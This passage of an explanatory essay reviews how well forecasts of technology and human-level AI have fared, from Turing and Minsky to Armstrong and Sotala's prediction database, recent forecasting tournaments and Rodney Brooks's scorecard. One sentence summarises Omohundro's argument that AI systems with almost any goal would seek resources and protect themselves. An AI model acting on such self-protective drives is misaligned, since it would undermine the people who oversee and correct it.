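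Part of their dispute is about data. Karnofsky relied on Armstrong's totals for Kurzweil, and Luu showed that the totals don't give the share of predictions that came true. Luu also found entries in Arb's data that hardly count as predictions, such as a series of questions about whether computers would make professional sport too predictable, which Arb had marked as right. A reader challenged another entry, Heinlein's prediction that a continent-wide electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb had marked it correct, apparently because planes have autopilots, but agreed to change it to ambiguous.

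Much of the remaining difference comes from scoring standards. Karnofsky sets aside near misses and ambiguous results, while Luu drops only the ambiguous ones and counts a near miss as a miss. This rule can't explain the whole difference between the science-fiction writers and Luu's futurists. Even with every ambiguous result counted as wrong, as in the last column of the table, Heinlein is correct 28 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for Dixon. Luu accepts that the three writers would still score well above his futurists. The writers may have been better predictors, or Arb may have accepted more predictions that were vague or easy. To find out, one judge would have to score both groups by the same rules.

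Karnofsky and Luu also disagree about what counts as a good result. Karnofsky admits he has no numerical benchmark and relies on his sense of how hard the predictions were. By that standard, someone whose surprising predictions come true half the time is worth listening to, even if nobody should bet on any single one. Luu asks whether each prediction was true as written. His standard is better for testing the dates in a timeline, because the year is part of the claim, but Karnofsky's is better for judging whether the events are worth thinking about.

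Luu objects that care and stated probabilities improve modern AI forecasts only if the numbers come from real knowledge of the subject. He argues that some elaborate models depend heavily on one uncertain input, such as how much cheaper computing will become, and that the extra detail makes this guess harder to notice. Karnofsky is right that more effort should improve forecasts, but the record of three science-fiction writers can't show by how much.

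### The Year 2000 and the problem of confidence

A forecast by a professional team did about as well as Asimov and Clarke. Karnofsky calls *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, one of the most respected products of professional futurism. Luke Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016) discusses a 2002 paper in which Albright judged about 45 per cent of the book's technology forecasts accurate.

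According to Karnofsky, Muehlhauser thinks Kahn and Wiener were 90 to 95 per cent confident in these forecasts, which would make them badly overconfident. Calibration is how well a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 100 events a 90 per cent chance each, about 90 of them happen.

Researchers often measure forecasts with the Brier score, the average of

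(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25. If Kahn and Wiener had given every forecast a 90 per cent chance and 45 per cent came true, their score would be 0.45, much worse than always saying 50 per cent. If they had given every forecast a 45 per cent chance, they would have scored about 0.25 with exactly the same list of predictions.

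Karnofsky accepts that past forecasters were overconfident, but thinks a hit rate of 40 to 50 per cent on interesting predictions still shows useful foresight. The Brier score alone can't show whether he is right, because it doesn't measure how difficult the predictions were. Getting 45 per cent right would be remarkable if almost nobody expected the events, but poor if most people did.

Futurists rarely state probabilities, so in most cases nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. A timeline that lists an event under a single year also leaves out the probability, so readers can't tell whether the author thinks the event is almost certain by then or only slightly more likely than not.

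### How far ahead anyone has tested forecasts

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review published by Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence on forecasts of ten years or more and concluded that it is hard to learn much from past ones. Many are too imprecise to judge, and even for precise ones it can be difficult to find out what happened. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities and had little to gain from being accurate. There is also usually no simple method to compare their forecasts with, such as assuming that nothing changes. Muehlhauser adds that very few studies were designed to show which factors made some forecasts better than others.

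Karnofsky mentions two other papers from Muehlhauser's review, which found overall accuracy of 76 and 37 per cent. Averaging such figures would be a mistake, because forecasters can score highly on easy predictions without unusual skill.

The best-known evidence on experts comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected precise forecasts with probabilities. In a passage from *Superforecasting* that Luu quotes, Tetlock says his experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". He adds that there is no evidence anyone can predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious and the occasional lucky hit.

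This finding doesn't transfer directly to technology. A revolution can depend on a chain of coincidences, while many technological forecasts only require judging whether a trend will continue. Someone in 1980 could reasonably have expected computers to keep getting smaller and faster. Luu uses this example to explain why some technology experts seem to see further ahead than Tetlock's forecasters did. The timing of a breakthrough is more like that of a revolution, since the exact year can depend on one company's decision or one team's idea.

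Tetlock and colleagues returned to the question in 2023 with *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, a study of forecasts up to 25 years out. Slow-moving political variables are easier to forecast than revolutions, but they differ from a technology whose performance might double every year.

Armstrong's audits of Kurzweil's predictions cover 10 and 20 years, and Albright's scoring of *The Year 2000* covers about 33. Arb's scoring of Asimov's 1964 predictions for 2014 covers about 50 years, the longest span in these studies, but it only counts hits and misses. Measuring calibration requires forecasts with stated probabilities, and the longest span for those is 25 years.

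## How predictions of human-level AI have fared

For more than 75 years, researchers have predicted when human-level AI would arrive, and the earliest of those dates passed decades ago. The machines came much later than predicted, if at all. On narrower questions, however, forecasters in recent years have often underestimated what models would be able to do within the next few years.

### The early dates

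Alan Turing made the most precise of the early predictions in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought that in about 50 years, a computer with a storage capacity of about 10^9 would play his imitation game so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it after five minutes of questions.

The hardware Turing predicted arrived on time, but the software took about 25 years longer than he expected. If he meant binary digits, 10^9 is 125 megabytes, and an ordinary personal computer could store more than that by 2000. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled a third of the judges at an event in London, but it posed as a 13-year-old boy writing in a foreign language, which excused many of its mistakes. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a more convincing test for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Their judges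 chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine side by side, and picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time.

In 1958 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, and Allen Newell made a prediction with a clear test, that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon made a broader prediction without a clear test, that within 20 years machines would be capable of doing "any work a man can do". That was false in 1985, and in late 2026 no robot can do the work of a plumber or a nurse.

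In 1967, Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected researchers to have "substantially" solved the problem of creating AI within a generation. Three years later, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him in *Life* magazine as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky later said that Darrach had misquoted him.

The table adds four predictions from the list of timeline analyses kept by AI Impacts.

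| Forecaster | Year | Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | 1950 | A machine fools the average judge 30% of the time | About 2000 | Late; met by 2025 |
| Simon and Newell | 1958 | A computer is world chess champion | 1968 | Late; met in 1997 |
| Simon | 1965 | Machines can do any work people do | 1985 | Failed; still not met |
| Minsky | 1967 | Researchers have "substantially" solved AI | Within a generation | Failed on most readings |
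| Minsky, as quoted in *Life* | 1970 | A machine has average human intelligence | 1973–1978 | Failed |
| I. J. Good | 1970 | Human-level AI | 1993, give or take a decade | Failed |
| Hans Moravec | 1978 | Thinking machines, if software keeps pace with hardware | 1988 | Failed |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | Human-level AI or beyond | Before 2023 | Failed |
| Peter Voss | 2007 | Human-level AI | Before 2017, probably by 2012 | Failed |

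Good, a British statistician, thought his date could be met if electronic parts became cheap, fast and well organised enough, or if researchers came to understand how language works. Moravec's hardware forecast was also wrong, so his condition about software does not excuse him. A personal computer of 1988 performed a few million operations a second, while Kurzweil's lower estimates for a brain were 10^14, tens of millions of times more. Moravec later moved his date to "well before 2050".

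Some forecasts cover too wide a range of dates to be proved wrong soon. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff allowed one to 50 years for a general theory of intelligence and another ten or 15 to build the machine, so any date from 1996 to 2050 would fit his forecast.

### The 2012 database

Famous failures could give a misleading picture, because people remember the boldest claims. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a larger collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had gathered them from the literature for the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Of these predictions, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

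The predictions came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each to one year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50 per cent chance, or the median expert's answer in a survey. If a forecaster gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligence, Armstrong used that date unchanged. These rules can distort what people meant. "Within 100 years" could become a prediction of 50 years, while "in about 100 years" would stay at 100.

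Gaps of 50 years between the predicted dates were common, but in more than a third of the predictions, the forecaster expected human-level AI 16 to 25 years later. This was true of 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala labelled as expert (34 per cent) and 13 of the 33 others (39 per cent). The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else, and that recent forecasts might contain the same errors as the old ones.

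A date about 20 years away suits a forecaster because it is soon enough to make the work seem important but too distant for anyone to check for most of a career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They found little support for it, as only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

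The similarity to failed predictions is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a correct forecast made 20 years ahead would sit in the same part of the graph as a wrong one. The graph therefore can't show which of the remaining forecasts will fail. A steady 20-year wait is still suspicious, because the predicted date moves forward with the calendar. In 2013, Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen calculated that someone who knew only that the field had gone about 60 years without human-level AI might predict a median wait of about 60 more years. By that method, the wait should grow with each year that AI falls short of human level, so a forecaster who keeps it at 20 years needs evidence of progress.

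### A misread spreadsheet column

The finding about experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Eight columns recorded how people had arrived at their predictions, and one of these was called "expert authority". It applied to 62 entries, the same as the number of supposed experts. The label seems to have covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts, while an expert who argued from a model counted as a non-expert.

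Kurzweil, Moravec, Good, Jürgen Schmidhuber and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were therefore each counted at least once as an expert and at least once as a non-expert. Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was counted as an expert. Sotala (2016) confirmed the mistake in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. He had coded the data one way, and its meaning was then misunderstood. He noted that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

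Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecasters' actual fields. In the table, AGI researchers are those who work specifically on general intelligence.

| Group | Predictions 10–25 years ahead | Predictions more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, with AGI researchers twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose a date 10 to 25 years away. Some clustering remains, but it is less striking than in the 2012 paper because about the same share of predictions is spread over 15 years instead of ten. Armstrong warned that the data were "incredibly sparse".

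AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a more thorough revision. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey averages and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and added some missing predictions, leaving 65. The median of Armstrong's single-year estimates stayed at 2030. When AI Impacts instead recorded the earliest year by which each statement implied that AI was more likely than not, the median was 2037.

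Predictions made before and after 2000 put human-level AI a similar number of years away, which fits the suspicion that the predicted date keeps getting later. The exceptions were six predictions from before 1980, all of which had waits below the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so only 1.6 per cent of the time, so the founders' generation seems to have been more optimistic than later forecasters. A forecaster's age had almost no relation to the predicted wait.

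AI Impacts also compared the public statements with surveys of similar people and found that the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later. People with exciting views are more likely to publish them. Optimists are also more likely to specialise in general intelligence, which probably explains part of the gap between AGI researchers and their colleagues. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* puts that gap at about five years between the most optimistic members of each group and about 60 years between the least optimistic.

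The correction shows that experts and non-experts predicted different dates, but not that the experts' dates were more accurate. We can't judge that until we can compare the predictions with what happened.

### Five famous predictions

Armstrong and Sotala repeated the claim about experts in a second paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), two years before Grace found the error. The paper's case studies, which don't depend on that claim, try to judge five well-known works by what readers could have known at the time.

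The first was the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name. Minsky and three colleagues thought ten people could make a "significant advance" in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. Few people were better qualified to make such a forecast. The four had built machines or programming tools, they broke the problem into parts, and computers could already do calculations that had required highly skilled people. But nobody yet knew how much harder conversation would be for a machine than arithmetic. Computers also had very little memory. The IBM 701, which one of the four had designed, held 73,728 bits, or about nine kilobytes.

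The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had no background in AI when he attacked the field in *Alchemy and AI* (1965). He described a cycle in which early success led to grand claims and then to unexpected difficulty, and he identified ambiguity in language and the importance of context as obstacles. Both remained obstacles for decades. But he went too far in suggesting that digital computers might be near their limit and that progress would need a different kind of machine. The language models of the 2020s run on digital computers and handle ambiguity and context well.

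In 1965, a reader who judged by credentials would have believed the Dartmouth group over Dreyfus, and would have been wrong for about 50 years. None of the Dartmouth group's tasks was complete when Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2014. Machines have since learned to use language, so the organisers were right that this was possible but far too optimistic about how long it would take.

John Searle's 1980 "Chinese room" argument holds that a program could converse perfectly without understanding anything. It gives no date and sets no limit on what machines can do, but Armstrong and colleagues extracted three testable claims from the intuitions behind it. They judged two correct, including the claim that programs built from hand-written symbols and rules would not succeed. They considered it too early to judge the third, that a team using brain-like parts would beat one using ordinary programming.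 Neural networks have since become the more successful approach, which supports a loose reading of the third claim, but they are ordinary software and only slightly resemble a brain.

The fourth case was Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, which were respectable but far less accurate than he claimed. The last was Steve Omohundro's argument that AI systems with almost any goal would seek resources and protect themselves. Armstrong and colleagues thought the argument showed that this could happen, but needed further assumptions to show that it very probably would. Across the five cases, they trusted explicit models more than experts' intuitions. Five hand-picked examples can't establish that models are generally more reliable, but they do show that reputation can be a poor guide to accuracy.

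### Forecasts that were too slow

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* measures forecasters' accuracy in a way that Armstrong and Sotala's database couldn't. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts gave probabilities for events in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, so the experts' knowledge gave them no clear advantage on short-range questions.

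Superforecasters and subject experts both underestimated AI progress. The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its participants predicted lower scores than AI later achieved on three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave it 8.6 per cent. In July 2025, AI systems from two companies reached the gold-medal standard.

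Even after a few years of surprises, experts still underestimated some AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers forecasts for the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of problems from programming contests. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14 per cent in 2026, but GPT-5.2 solved 33 per cent. The comparison is loose because the benchmark's problems change over time, and GPT-5.2's score may not come from the set the question specified. However, a different set would have to be much easier to account for a score more than twice the forecast.

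A quarter of the superforecasters came closer, expecting at least 60 per cent by 2030. Disagreement of this size is normal for the panel, so its median can be badly wrong even when a sizeable minority is right. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between people and the rest from each person's own uncertainty.

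Murphy and colleagues also report that the median expert on the same panel gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of those problems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). If mathematicians accept the result as a solution, it will have come 14 years before the forecast's deadline.

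The forecast in *AI 2027* was too fast for 2025, when events moved at about two-thirds of its predicted pace. AI also still hasn't caught up with the best human forecasters. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, cites two predictions of when it will. Nate Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen expected one to two. In the paper's test, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, modestly worse than the superforecasters' score. *FutureEval Spring Results* covers a later contest with 173 bots on events from January to May 2026. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the 297 questions and beat the leading bots. Cowen's prediction could still prove right, but little of his one-to-two-year period remains.

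### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018, Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every year until 2050, when he will be 95. He predicted that most of the events would happen "no earlier than" a given year, and that others would happen "by" a given year or "not in my lifetime".

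Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, thinks his forecasts "held up pretty well", though they were slightly too optimistic overall. In one of his best, he predicted that a widely accepted "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027 from an idea researchers had already published. Large language models fit this prediction, and the paper behind them appeared in 2017. He admits he had no idea it would be language models, and at the start of 2023 he still expected something else.

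He counts some clear misses. He expected people to be using conversational agents with long-term context by 2025, but he says language models still lack the lasting memory this would need. He might deserve partial credit, because some chatbots now recall earlier conversations. He also failed to foresee how quickly SpaceX would increase Falcon 9 launches, which grew by 38 per cent a year for eight years.

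In mid-2026 Brooks replaced his long tables with shorter ones. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he scored seven predictions early because he considered their outcomes certain.

| Prediction | Date | Brooks's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Right |
| A major city reserves an area for driverless cars | No earlier than 2027 | Right |
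| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | No earlier than 2027 | Right |
| A robot gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | No earlier than 2028 | Right |
| Robots carry parcels from the van into the house | No earlier than 2028 | Right |
| Regular orbital flights for paying customers | No earlier than 2027 | Right |
| Suborbital tourist flights more than once a week | By 2026 | Wrong, too optimistic |

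Six out of seven is a good result, but all six correct predictions were that something would not happen yet, and such predictions come true even if the event never happens. The only prediction that required something to happen failed. Brooks himself says that several of his correct predictions were still far too optimistic. Electric cars, for example, made up less than 8.5 per cent of US sales in 2025, and he has seen no convincing demonstration of a robot that can take a parcel to the door.

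His treatment of Waymo, Google's driverless taxi service, is more debatable. In 2018 he predicted that no driverless taxi would pick people up and drop them off wherever they liked in a major US city before 2032. By the start of 2025 he was using one in San Francisco. He doesn't count this as a miss, because remote staff advise the cars when they get stuck. The cars do depend on this help. During a power cut in December 2025, Waymos blocked junctions across the city while they waited for people to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. But he accepted services with remote help for his prediction about 50 cities. By the same standard, his 2032 prediction would be wrong by at least seven years.

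Nineteen of Brooks's 2018 predictions are still open. Five are marked "not in my lifetime", and the rest have dates from 2030 onwards. He predicted that a robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog would arrive no earlier than 2048, and he doesn't expect to live to see one that understands people as a six-year-old does. There is no agreed test for either, so these predictions may be as hard to score as those of human-level AI.

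### Defined tests, deployment and general intelligence

Predictions about a defined test have the best record, but only in the sense that most of the predicted events eventually happened. The events predicted early on happened decades late, and many predicted more recently happened sooner than expected. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to write high-school essays better than people by 2026. By the end of 2022, students were handing in essays written by ChatGPT. In the 2023 survey by Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues, researchers gave AI at least an even chance of building a payment-processing website and of fine-tuning a language model by 2028. Coding agents were doing both kinds of work by 2026.

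A clear test also gives developers a target. They can train on similar problems and measure every improvement, which probably helps explain why scores rise faster than forecasters expect. For the same reason, a high score may be weaker evidence of general ability than forecasters assumed when they wrote the question.

Optimistic forecasts about deployment have fared worse, at least for machines that have to work in the physical world. Brooks keeps a list of 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that were circulating in 2017, mostly by company executives. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025. By his count none had come true, even late, though he uses "self-driving" in its original sense of a car that needs no human help. After building a working prototype, a company still has to deal with rare situations, safety rules, factories and costs. Waymo served five US cities in 2025 and planned to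 reach ten in 2026. It would then have to add another 40 in 2027 to prove Brooks wrong. Chatbots spread much faster because people could use them on phones and computers they already owned.

Predictions of general intelligence have done worst. Every one in the table of early dates failed, and forecasters have had almost no chance to learn from their errors. Armstrong and Sotala drew on research which found that experts judge well on repeated tasks with quick feedback, such as weather forecasting, and badly on unique events. Someone who predicts human-level AI 20 years ahead gets feedback only once, late in their career, and even then people may dispute whether the machine counts.

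They also separated progress that needs only money and steady work from progress that needs a new idea. Engineers can often estimate how long the first kind will take, but nobody can say when a mathematician will prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who uses a trend in computing to predict when human-level AI will arrive is assuming that it needs no new idea. Faster progress in recent years gives that assumption more support than it had in 1970 or 1993, but does not show that it is true.

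Shane Legg's forecast will soon be tested. In 2009, before he co-founded DeepMind, he expected human-level AI in 2028, and in 2012 he stood by that date. The forecast was 19 years ahead, well within the range that Armstrong and Sotala distrusted. If Legg is right, his reasoning about neuroscience and AI will be worth re-examining. But with 95 forecasts spread over more than a century, at least one was likely to be close whenever human-level AI arrived.
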